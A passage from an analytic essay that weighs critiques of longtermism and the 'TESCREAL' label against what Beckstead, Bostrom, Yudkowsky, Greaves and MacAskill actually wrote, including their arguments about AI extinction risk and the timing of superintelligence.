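Nathalie Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* (2026) begins with Musk, whose company SpaceX sold its shares partly on the claim that AGI or superintelligence is near. Maréchal describes these as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings" and says that, according to "this belief system", they may be the moral equals of people. For the claim about moral equality, she links to a paper on Bostrom's website and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that argues for giving AIs autonomy, rather than to anything from Musk. She then says that believers expect to upload their minds, and describes a cult that wants "to automate away human labor, agency, creativity, and autonomy".

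Maréchal's argument moves from the billionaire to the philosophers in the phrase "this belief system". Maréchal attributes one person's sales pitch and other people's moral thesis to the same believers, then assigns them a single aim. But someone could clearly accept the thesis and reject the aim. A philosopher who thinks that a conscious AI would have moral standing might conclude that nobody should build one, since a company would own it. Musk can sell shares on the promise of AGI without having any opinion about its moral status. OpenAI's definition of AGI concerns economically valuable work and doesn't require sentience.

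Maréchal directs her most serious charge, a "coup from above", at "billionaire believers", and her case against Musk rests on actions such as spreading hate speech and helping to end foreign aid programmes. That case would be just as strong if she left out Bostrom and the forum. The researchers would then face no charge, because she offers no evidence that they want to make people superfluous.

In *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, published by the Reactionary Politics Research Network, Diana Wallens (2026) starts from the warnings about AI, grouping former employees who have become "whistleblowers" with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. She asks why the companies refuse to shut down their systems if extinction is imminent. She grants that whistleblowers' motives "may vary at an individual level", but explains the warnings by ideologies that have "inundated" the industry, above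 all TESCREAL. According to her subtitle, the warnings conceal "true reactionary aims".

Wallens's question is fair to put to a chief executive, and she is right that asking for regulation is not the same as stopping. But it makes no sense when put to a former employee, who can't switch anything off and has few options left besides a public warning. So the inconsistency that is supposed to reveal a hidden motive exists only for the executives. Wallens adds that longtermist reasoning is convenient for "AI supporters", which may be true, but a whistleblower is hardly one. And if motives vary between individuals, she needs evidence about each of them, which a summary of seven ideologies does not provide. Her argument would be stronger if it covered only executives who warn of a disaster while continuing to build AI.

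In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger from the Rationalist community, responds to the related suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction for commercial gain. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The survey makes it hard to treat the warnings as a company product, but it is weaker evidence about ideology, since academics can absorb ideas too. Alexander also points out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This suggests they are sincere, but Gebru and Torres could accept that, because their account requires the ideas to have come before the companies.

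Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, draws more cautious conclusions from the overlap. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published there in October 2026, he coined the term "REL nexus" for Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, leaving out the transhumanist half of the acronym. He finds them "ubiquitous" both among the people who develop AI and among those who warn about it. He means the claim to cover both groups, and a count of how many people in each belong to the nexus would strengthen it.

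Three weeks earlier, in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, Marshall had mentioned that Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, spent his formative years in London's Rationalist scene. Marshall called the popular versions of these ideas absurd and said their prominence among people who fear AI gave him pause. Still, he warned that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine" (ERL was his abbreviation for these ideas at the time). Even if everything he writes about Coxon's background is true, it doesn't show whether the systems are dangerous.

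## How accurately do the critiques quote researchers?

Much of the case against existential-risk researchers rests on quotations, and three come up repeatedly: a passage by Nick Beckstead about rich and poor countries, Bostrom's ranking of humanity's priorities, and Yudkowsky's reply on Twitter about how many people may die to prevent AGI. Defenders complain that critics, above all Torres, take such lines out of context. Readers can check much of this complaint without taking a side on longtermism.

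The fullest exchange followed two essays that Torres published in 2021, in Current Affairs and Aeon. Avital Balwit, in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, accused Torres of selective quotation. Torres, in *A Harmful Idea*, reproduced about half of Balwit's text and answered it almost line by line. Torres objected that Balwit, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, was defending her boss. Her job is a good reason to check her quotations, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

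### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead argued that, from a global perspective, the path our descendants take over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years matters most. In the introduction he considers how this would change ordinary judgements about doing good. People whose lives we save affect others, who affect others in turn, and Beckstead calls these consequences "ripple effects". He suggests that saving lives in poor countries may have smaller ripple effects, because richer countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. He writes that saving a life is about equally important in either place by ordinary humanitarian standards, but that he now finds it more plausible that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important", other things being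 equal.

In Current Affairs, Torres used the passage to argue that longtermism could support white supremacy. Torres uses the term in an academic sense, to mean a social system that preserves white people's advantages whether or not anyone believes in racial superiority.

Balwit objects that Torres judged a 198-page thesis by three sentences. Torres mentioned that Ord praised the thesis, and Balwit replies that Ord might have been praising any of the other 197 pages. She also points out that Beckstead never called anyone's life intrinsically more valuable. He made an instrumental argument that a person in a rich country might be better placed to prevent a catastrophe or to invent something that later generations need. Finally, she notes that Beckstead's claim applies only if other things are equal. She argues that they are not, because donations go further in poor countries, so she thinks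 the passage has no clear practical consequences.

Torres kept the qualifier when quoting Beckstead. Balwit herself says that it appears in the quoted line, although she slightly misquotes Beckstead's wording as "all else being equal".

Torres replies that the objection is to a theory that prefers saving people in rich countries even in principle, and does not concern intrinsic value. Torres argues that a theory implying we should kill babies would be badly wrong even if there were always practical reasons not to kill them. Torres also says the passage follows from the main argument of the thesis and is not a stray remark.

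The qualifier matters a great deal to a donor. Suppose that saving a life in a rich country did ten times as much good for the future but cost a hundred times as much. A given sum would then still do ten times as much good in a poor country, and Beckstead's sentence would still be true. But the qualifier makes no difference when the costs are the same. If a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients who differ only in where they live, Beckstead's reasoning favours the patient from the rich country. Torres is troubled by this sort of case, and Balwit's point about donations doesn't answer it.

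Balwit also makes the passage sound more detached than it is. It comes from a section headed "Why the question is practically significant", in which Beckstead reports his own change of mind. Just before the passage, he writes that he now considers reducing suffering on factory farms much less important, compared with other things, than he used to.

Torres, however, reads more into the thesis than Beckstead wrote. Beckstead explains on its second page that by "important" he means only having good or bad consequences for the world in general. He later sets aside justice, special obligations and how much the present generation should sacrifice. Torres paraphrases the conclusion as "we should care more about people in rich countries", which requires a moral premise that Beckstead deliberately left out. Torres also imagines a runaway trolley and writes that Beckstead would apparently let it kill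 one actual person so that five merely possible people could be born. Nothing in the disputed passage supports this, and the questions Beckstead set aside count against it.

The passage also doesn't follow from longtermism alone, because it depends on the claim that ripple effects are larger and better in rich countries. Shortly before making that claim, Beckstead admits that nobody knows how much ordinary actions affect the distant future, or how positively. If inequality between countries makes the world less stable, for example, saving lives in poor countries might do more for later generations.

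So Torres quoted Beckstead accurately and found a real implication of his views about consequences. The charge of supporting white supremacy is Torres's own inference, and it needs further premises about what people ought to do and what they would do in practice. Some effective altruists who admire the thesis also called the passage objectionable, and one said Beckstead should have added how much cheaper it is to save a life in a poor country.

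### Bostrom's first four priorities

Torres quoted Bostrom as writing that "priority number one, two, three and four should … be to reduce existential risk". The line comes from his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", in which he argues that losing the chance to settle space would be far worse than settling it late. Balwit points out that the sentence begins "for standard utilitarians". In her view, Bostrom was working out the implications of an ethical theory he does not hold. She says he isn't even a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results.

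Leaving out the opening words makes Bostrom seem to be telling everyone, not just utilitarians, to put existential risk first. A critic of utilitarianism could accept the original claim about utilitarians, and might even use it as an argument against them.

Torres does not deny that the words were there, but replies that the target was the view Bostrom articulates, not Bostrom himself, and that Singer also discusses "Bostrom's view" in this way. Torres adds that the qualifier changes little, because total utilitarianism is integral to this kind of longtermism. In support, Torres quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who told an effective altruism conference that the simplest argument for the long-term future assumes hedonistic total utilitarianism, the version that measures well-being by pleasure and pain.

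It is reasonable to criticise a view without asking who holds it. But Torres also calls Bostrom a leading TESCREAList, and evidence for that has to show what Bostrom himself believes. Keeping the qualifier would hardly have weakened Torres's argument, because it supports the claim that the ranking depends on utilitarianism.

Torres could have made the point with a better quotation. Beckstead cites a 2012 paper in which Bostrom, writing in his own voice, argues that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration whenever we act out of an impersonal concern" for humankind. This claim is also conditional, but it applies much more broadly, to anyone trying to help humanity as a whole, whether or not they are a utilitarian. It still leaves room for duties to family and friends. Torres also cites Bostrom's warning, which Singer had quoted, that altruism is too scarce to waste on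 "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Torres was roughly right about Bostrom's priorities, but the shortened quotation misrepresents the sentence it came from.

Balwit has a similar complaint about another line, from "The Future of Humanity", in which Bostrom describes a catastrophe from which civilisation could recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres used the line to argue that longtermism makes people care less about such disasters. According to Balwit, Torres left out the next sentence, in which Bostrom says that perhaps we should simply view both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

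Torres answers that the words "unimaginably bad" play almost no role in Bostrom's writings as a whole, whereas the concept of existential risk plays a large one. This is a good answer to the question of how Bostrom would divide a budget, since calling two things unimaginably bad doesn't tell anyone how much to spend on each. But it is a poor answer on whether he is callous about massacres, which the omitted sentence directly addresses. Torres should have quoted that sentence and then argued that it changes nothing.

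Balwit is not always careful with Torres's words either. She writes that Torres conflates declining to call climate change an existential risk with not caring about it at all. Torres asks where they said so, and denies ever making such a strong claim. The passage Balwit quotes supports that denial. In it, Torres says longtermists believe we "ought not to worry much about" problems that are not existential risks. One can dispute that too, but worrying little is different from not caring at all. Balwit's evidence that longtermists have helped direct millions to climate charities refutes a stronger claim than the one Torres made.

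### Yudkowsky on how many people may die

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for Time, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs and wrote that nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to achieve this. Someone on Twitter then noted his reference to nuclear risk and asked how many people were "allowed to die to prevent AGI". Yudkowsky answered that there should be enough survivors, close enough together, to form "a viable reproductive population", with a margin for safety and a lasting supply of food. As long as that was true, he added, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

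Torres quoted the whole answer in Truthdig in June 2023 and called it "the dark side of TESCREALism". Torres interprets Yudkowsky as thinking that nuclear war is worth risking because survivors could eventually rebuild, colonise space and create utopia, whereas AGI would leave no survivors.

Yudkowsky later deleted the post, reportedly because he worried that some people would misread it as support for a nuclear first strike. That reason does not imply that he had changed his mind. Torres does not mention the deletion, which may have come after the article.

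Yudkowsky's defenders say that he was comparing two terrible outcomes, not recommending either. They are right that the post doesn't call for a first strike. In the Time article, force is a way to stop a country from building what an international agreement forbids. One critic, who also saw no evidence that he wanted a first strike, still thought it fair to conclude that he would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI. That seems right. Some defenders compared his answer to nuclear deterrence, in which a country threatens a war it hopes never to fight. But a country can make that threat without preferring war to the alternative, whereas Yudkowsky apparently does prefer it.

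It is harder to say whether the answer reveals longtermism. Someone as sure as Yudkowsky that AGI would kill everyone could prefer a war that left any survivors because it would kill fewer people, without caring about future generations at all. If the risk of extinction from AI were only 10%, the expected deaths among eight billion people would be 800 million, far fewer than in a war certain to kill, say, five billion. Someone who cared only about living people would then choose to run the risk from AI, but a longtermist might still choose the war, because extinction would also mean no future generations. Yudkowsky puts the risk far above 10%, so his answer doesn't show which of these positions he holds.

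His wording does favour Torres's reading, though. Someone who cared only about people alive today would have no particular reason to demand a population that can reproduce, or to mention the stars. Read literally, his minimum would also permit the deaths of nearly everyone on Earth. But he also shows concern for people alive now. In the Time article he writes about children who did not choose any of this and would die with everyone else. Torres quoted the answer accurately and could reasonably see a concern for the far future in it, but went too far in treating that concern as the whole explanation.

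### Criticisms that fit Bostrom but miss later authors

Another defender, Haydn Belfield, concedes more than Balwit does. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to a short book in which Torres made many of the same arguments. He accepted that many of the criticisms apply to Bostrom, but argued that they don't apply to later longtermists, especially Ord, MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves.

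Belfield's best example is the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's definition counts even a fair and lasting society as a catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity, as Cremer and Kemp complained. Ord's definition refers instead to the destruction of humanity's potential. He proposes a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would decide what to do with that potential before making any irreversible changes. Belfield argues that if people then chose to stay on Earth and never become posthuman, longtermists would not have to call it a catastrophe.

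He also argues that longtermism does not require total utilitarianism or vast numbers of simulated people. Ord appeals to several moral traditions, including obligations to the past, and trillions of people could live in the future even if humanity never left Earth.

Belfield's response is weaker on tiny probabilities. Torres attacked the claim that a minute reduction in extinction risk can be worth more than saving many people now alive. Belfield replied that the real numbers are larger, since Ord puts the risk this century at about one in six and good policies might reduce it by 1–10%. But a donor can at best make a worldwide arms-control treaty slightly more likely, as a commenter pointed out. If a gift raised the chance of a treaty by one percentage point, and the treaty lowered existential risk by one percentage point, the gift would lower the risk by one hundredth of a percentage point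 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). A typical gift would do much less, so the later authors still face the problem that Torres described.

Belfield's distinction does count against Torres, who told Balwit that the target was the longtermism of Bostrom and of recent work by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill. Torres cannot rely on Bostrom's definition to criticise the other three. Torres also objects to the view more than to the word "longtermist". In one part of the reply Torres is willing to be called a longtermist, though not of Bostrom's sort, and in another Torres denies being one.

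### The acknowledgements in MacAskill's book

In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an article by Torres about MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. In the acknowledgements, MacAskill had thanked a number of climate experts for their advice. Among other charges, Torres contended that five of them had not been consulted.

John Halstead, who had contributed a report on climate change to MacAskill's research team, replied on the team's behalf in *A Letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists* (2022). He wrote that the team had consulted four of the five, and that it had contacted the fifth, who had no time to comment, and credited that person by mistake. He promised to correct the error in future editions. He added that the team had consulted about 106 experts for the whole book, and that MacAskill states immediately after the list that his advisers do not necessarily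 agree with him.

Halstead complained mainly about the Bulletin. Its climate editor had asked the team about the charge before publication, and the team had told her it was false. The Bulletin published the charge anyway, with an editor's note, and then repeated it on Twitter. When Halstead asked for a correction and an apology, the Bulletin declined both and said the note gave readers "balance".

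According to Halstead, the charge was right about one name and wrong about four. He offered to supply evidence, but his letter doesn't include any. One wrong name in a long list is a mistake worth correcting, but it doesn't suggest that anyone invented the rest. Readers of the article could at least see from the note that the researchers disputed the claim. Going by Halstead's description of the tweet, people who saw only that got the charge without the denial. Emails could settle whether a team consulted someone, so an editor could have asked for them instead of printing both versions. The dispute has little bearing on longtermism, since a careless list of acknowledgements would not make MacAskill's arguments any worse.

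### Are a few old remarks good evidence about a field?

Balwit complains that Torres treats sentences from philosophy papers as direct policy advice. If we read all philosophy this way, she jokes, we would worry about letting philosophy professors near trolleys. Torres replies that existential-risk research has an activist side. Torres says the researchers want to change the world and have influenced very powerful people, so critics should examine their prescriptions carefully. Beckstead's thesis gives Torres some support, because Beckstead wanted his argument to affect practical priorities.

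*Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, helps to explain why the two sides misunderstand each other. Some people follow "decoupling" norms, under which it is reasonable to ask whether a claim is true without considering what it might imply. In policy debates, people usually follow "contextualizing" norms and hold speakers responsible for the likely implications of what they say. Someone who says that one outcome is worse than another may then seem to endorse whatever would prevent the worse one. Yudkowsky's answer about survivors is an obvious example. Ngo places some of the responsibility on speakers, and advises those used to decoupling to consider how others will interpret them.

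An informal remark can still be good evidence about the person who made it, sometimes better than a polished article, because people are often franker when they are not writing for publication. But it is weak evidence about their colleagues. Any large body of writing will contain some bad sentences. If, for example, 100 researchers each published 200 statements on moral questions and one statement in a thousand was alarming, a critic who read everything would find 20 alarming quotations, enough for a long essay, even though 99.9% of the statements were harmless. To show that a view is common in a field, a critic needs a survey, a representative sample of the literature, or evidence that other researchers cite the view and build on it. One defender of Beckstead's thesis reported finding nothing in the longtermist literature that developed its point about rich countries.

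Torres can also connect a quotation to a whole field by arguing that if a shocking conclusion follows from premises most researchers accept, those researchers are committed to it even if they have never said it. This form of argument is legitimate, but the critic has to show that the conclusion follows and that the researchers accept every premise. One of Beckstead's premises is a doubtful claim about ripple effects, and one of Bostrom's is the utilitarianism he named at the start of the quoted sentence. A safety researcher who wants to stop an AI system from killing people alive today may accept neither premise.

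The age of a text matters in a similar way. Bostrom and Yudkowsky helped found the study of risks from AI, so their early writing is important evidence of where the field's ideas came from. It is much weaker evidence of what someone who joined twenty years later believes, since that person may never have read "Astronomical Waste".

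## What do longtermist philosophers argue?

Longtermism has a modest version and a strong one. MacAskill defends the modest version in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), arguing that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit's reply to Torres, bases this version on three ideas: future people matter morally, there could be very many of them, and what we do today can affect how well their lives go. Someone can accept all three and still give most of her money to malaria charities, because a key priority need not be the only one or the largest.

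Critics often describe a more demanding view. According to The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a review of MacAskill's book, longtermists think our highest duty is to raise the odds, "however slightly", that humanity survives and colonises the Virgo supercluster of galaxies. Bostrom mentions the supercluster in a 2003 paper. Calling this duty the highest is closer to strong longtermism, which MacAskill has defended in academic work, but his book's argument does not depend on it.

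Ord relies even less on a single theory. In *The Precipice* (2020) he gives five reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe. It would harm people alive today and destroy everything that later generations might have had. It would also betray earlier generations, who left us things to look after and pass on. Running such risks is imprudent, which Ord considers a vice in civilisations as well as in people. And if there is no other intelligent life, the loss might matter to the whole universe. A reader who doubts that we owe anything to people who may never exist can still accept most of these reasons.

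### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend two theses about the most important decisions people face today. The axiological thesis is that every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The deontic thesis is that we ought to choose such an option. The "far future" begins at some distant date, perhaps a century from now, and "best" means best given what we know when we decide.

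Their argument is about how a society or a person should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose. They think it possible, "but far from obvious", that the far future also matters most in decisions about having a child or in narrower questions of policy. They say that the good we can do for the far future is many times larger than the good we can do now, but not that the good we can do now is small.

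"The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, uses bednets against malaria as a benchmark. These save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill then estimate how much $100 can reduce various risks and multiply by the expected number of future lives. Their main estimate of that number, 10^24, allows for some chance of space settlement and digital minds. Their most restricted estimate, 10^14, excludes both and assumes ten billion lives per century for a million years. The table gives the expected lives, or the equivalent in value, saved per $100.

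| Use of $100 | If 10^24 lives are to come | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

With the smallest future, only AI safety does better than bednets. This is awkward, because the AI estimate has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They admit that they have no quantitative evidence for this, but AI safety would still match bednets if it were 4,000 times less effective than they suppose. However, their figures date from 2021, when by their account only one major foundation focused on the problem,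 and it spent less than $30 million a year. They call this neglect crucial to the argument, because early money usually achieves more than later money.

The calculation assumes total utilitarianism and ranks options by expected value, which weights each possible result by its probability. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the conclusion holds without total utilitarianism, mainly because of AI. Extinction leaves nobody behind to be worse off, so some people will not count the missing generations as a loss. But if a dictator used superintelligence to make his regime permanent, a vast population might live badly for millions of years, and almost any moral view gives grounds to object to that.

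Longtermist philosophers' arguments depend on the premise that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs. If we discounted welfare by 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth as much as a life today. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting, though many economists use it.

The deontic thesis needs a further premise, because most people think that morality leaves us some freedom and forbids some means to good ends. Greaves and MacAskill argue that we ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. They deny that this would justify atrocities such as the Terror of the French Revolution. They say that constraints against killing are close to absolute and that a less bloody route to a similar good nearly always exists. Their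 central comparison also considers only far-future benefits that people can obtain "without net near-future harm". An executive who used the theory to excuse risking everyone's lives would have to ignore both limits.

### Why "Astronomical Waste" ranks safety above speed

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with what is lost by delaying space settlement. Stars are burning with nobody to use their energy. If our descendants could settle the Virgo supercluster, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives, or about 10^29 if computers can run human minds. The title refers to this loss from delay, although writers often use the phrase for the loss from extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*. It seems, then, that a utilitarian should put everything into faster technology.

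Bostrom then reverses the conclusion. Suppose the future could last a billion years and each year is equally valuable. A delay of ten million years loses 1% of that value. Extinction loses all of it, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1% on average, which makes the cut worth a delay of ten million years. More generally, if the future could last *T* years, reducing the risk by *p* is worth a delay of *p × T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom says a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

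The same arithmetic applies to a delay that someone might propose. Getting AGI ten years earlier would gain one hundred-millionth of a billion-year future. If rushing raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the expected loss would be one hundredth of that future, a million times as much.

Bostrom shows only that a delay of a few years hardly matters in itself, not that it makes anyone safer. Slower AI research could raise the total risk if it left humanity exposed to engineered pandemics for longer or let a careless developer take the lead. In that case, his reasoning would favour going faster.

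Ord has since questioned whether faster progress is good at all. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he imagines moving every kind of progress forward by a year. If humanity will end on a fixed date, for instance when the Sun burns out, people give up a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final, possibly much higher, quality. But if some future invention will destroy humanity, faster progress brings that invention forward too, so people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain nothing in return. Ord doesn't say which ending is likelier, and he is open to speeding up some kinds of progress, such as moral or institutional progress, while slowing down others.

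### When only people alive now count

Bostrom's ranking depends on counting people who may never exist. In the 2003 paper he also considers a "person-affecting" utilitarian, who does not regard the absence of future people as a loss. For her, sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of the six billion lives then in progress, a terrible disaster but one comparable in scale to world poverty and disease. She also has a reason to hurry the development of advanced technology if it could extend the lives of some people alive today, because they may otherwise die of old age first.

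Bostrom (2026) develops this second line of thought in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He counts only the interests of existing people and considers only "mundane" factors, excluding digital minds with moral status. He also assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, could reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from about 40 years to about 1,400. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the average person's expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

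In practice, developers can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in the basic model is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is more than nine years.

Bostrom's two papers can support opposite decisions from the same beliefs about AI, because they differ on whose lives count. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. In the 2026 model, launching now gives the average person an expected 1,120 years of life (0.8 × 1,400). Waiting gives about 990, mainly because 22% of people would die in the meantime. On the 2003 reasoning, with a billion-year future, the lower risk is worth a delay of 100 million years, so waiting ten years is clearly right.

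He summarizes his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. He says the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He added in the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered.

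Some readers took a simpler message from the paper. *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), the newsletter of an Anthropic co-founder, summarised it under a heading that said superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". The mathematician Olle Häggström took it as a case for accelerationism, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances (*Full speed ahead*). Bostrom is partly responsible for this. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and as one commenter complained, he often states such conclusions without repeating that they depend on a particular moral view.

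Even someone who cares only about existing people could reject his answer. Besides a long life for themselves, most people want their children to live and humanity to continue, and the model mostly leaves out these other wishes. Bostrom replied that governments' behaviour is closer to benefiting their current citizens than to treating all possible people equally. That is surely true, but voters who care less about future people than about themselves can still care whether humanity goes extinct. Another commenter pointed out that the model leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including them would lower the acceptable risk.

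### Tiny probabilities and a shorter future

Academic work on longtermism includes a good deal of criticism. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), published by Oxford University Press, contains 30 chapters by supporters and critics. Thorstad, one of the editors, is a prominent critic.

One problem is that maximizing expected value can mean choosing extreme long shots. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^18. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but almost certainly the thousand die and no one is saved. They call this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

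In reply they cite a result by Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas. It concerns a long series of gambles, each slightly less likely to pay off than the one before but with a far larger prize. Someone who prefers each gamble to the previous one ends up choosing a tiny chance of an enormous prize, which seems absurd. To avoid that, she must at some point turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of an arbitrarily small drop in the odds, which also seems unreasonable.

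Greaves and MacAskill add that a whole society does not face such tiny probabilities. They estimate that spending $1 billion has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which is ten times the one-in-a-million risk of death that justifies wearing a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride. A $10,000 donation, however, has a proportionally smaller chance of only one in ten billion. They concede that sensible everyday decisions rarely depend on odds that small. Their reply therefore works better for a government than for a donor.

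*Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025) summarises Thorstad as arguing that longtermists greatly overestimate the expected number of future people, partly because preventing one extinction does not prevent the next. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, which is Ord's figure for this century, humanity could expect to complete only five more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to six, a gain of one century rather than millions of years.

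The vast numbers therefore depend on Ord's forecast that risk will fall steeply. Some longtermists expect a well-aligned superintelligence to cause that fall. If they are right, the argument for protecting the long future also supports eventually building such a superintelligence.

### Can anyone steer the far future?

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace, but argue that some changes last. Extinction is permanent, and a regime that controlled a superintelligence might be nearly permanent. An action today that makes such an outcome less likely can affect the far future without anyone having to predict what life will be like then.

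It is hard to know whether an action will help or harm the far future. Greaves and MacAskill consider longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would not have thought of promoting science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. They reply that we should still act on our best estimate, while allowing for possibilities we have not thought of. This is a fair account of rational choice, but it won't reassure anyone who suspects that we are making a similar mistake. They also say it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. It is plausible that asteroid detection is more likely to help than to backfire, because it does little besides find asteroids. This is less obvious for AI safety work, because research that makes a system easier to control may also make it easier to sell.

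Thorstad also suggests, in *The scope of longtermism*, that the thesis is true of fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose, because options with far-future benefits large enough to outweigh everything else are rare. He could be right without refuting Greaves and MacAskill, who defend the thesis only for a few kinds of decision. But his objection would count against anyone who appeals to humanity's cosmic future when deciding whether to launch a product.

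### What do we owe people alive now?

Many people object mainly that longtermists neglect those who need help today. Greaves and MacAskill's numbers do imply that the next $100 should go to AI safety rather than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill deny that morality demands unlimited sacrifice, but say that rich societies are nowhere near any plausible limit.

Other philosophers doubt that high stakes create such a duty. Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that there are strong grounds for rejecting the principle behind it. He also points out that our choices affect which people will be born, so someone who owes her existence to a policy can hardly complain that it made her worse off. Greaves and MacAskill reply that, by the same reasoning, we would have no duty to protect future generations from climate change, a conclusion they consider clearly wrong.

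There are also moral views on which small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh one person's urgent need. Karri Heikkinen argues that Greaves and MacAskill have not shown these views to be clearly mistaken. Their best counterexample is a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, who may have a duty to serve even though serving would barely change any other individual's prospects. But they concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identifiable people, and a donor who switches from bednets to AI safety comes closer to doing that.

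The conflict is smaller when the danger is near. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in the Oxford volume that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts benefits to the present generation, would already justify much more government spending to prevent catastrophes.

### What follows for building AGI?

Greaves and MacAskill discuss superintelligence mainly as a danger. They recommend cooperation between countries and companies, and safety research, including the work of teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They do not argue for building superintelligence or call for a halt.

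Whether a longtermist should support a particular AI project depends on facts outside the theory, such as how likely the system is to escape control and who would build it otherwise. One longtermist might join a company because she thinks everyone is safer with a careful developer in the lead, while another might protest outside its offices because he thinks every new competitor speeds up the AI race.

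Longtermism undercuts one popular reason for racing, that the benefits would come sooner. A pause of a thousand years would take up one millionth of a billion-year future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the overall risk of extinction by more than 0.0001 percentage points. Bostrom's strongest argument for speed relies on counting only people alive now, a view longtermists usually argue against.

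If only superintelligence could make it possible to settle the galaxy, a total utilitarian would think that a permanent ban wastes almost all the value the future could hold. To that extent Torres is right that AGI belongs to the future some longtermists want, although this is a reason to build it safely one day, not to build it quickly. But strong longtermism doesn't require that future. In Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate, humanity stays on Earth without digital minds, and AI safety work still does more good than bednets. A longtermist who expected humanity to live well for a million years without superintelligence could support banning it permanently.

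## Do billionaires who praise or fund longtermism hold the philosophers' view?

Musk gave longtermism its most famous endorsement on 2 August 2022, when he shared a post about *What We Owe the Future*. Daily Times reported that he wrote, "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." Critics have often taken him at his word. In *An odd and peculiar ideology*, Menhard introduces an interview with Torres by calling longtermism the central school of thought of technology giants like Musk and Tallinn. But people can praise a book or fund research on extinction without agreeing with Greaves and MacAskill about why extinction would be bad. The donors' specific grants and actions are better evidence of their beliefs than their praise.

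### Musk's "close match"

Musk has given other signs of interest. He retweeted a recommendation of "Astronomical Waste" that called it probably the most important paper ever written. He often says that humanity must settle other planets to preserve "the light of consciousness". In 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research, and some of the money went to Bostrom's institute in Oxford. So he apparently shares at least two of MacAskill's ideas: that the distant future matters, and that people today can affect whether there is one.

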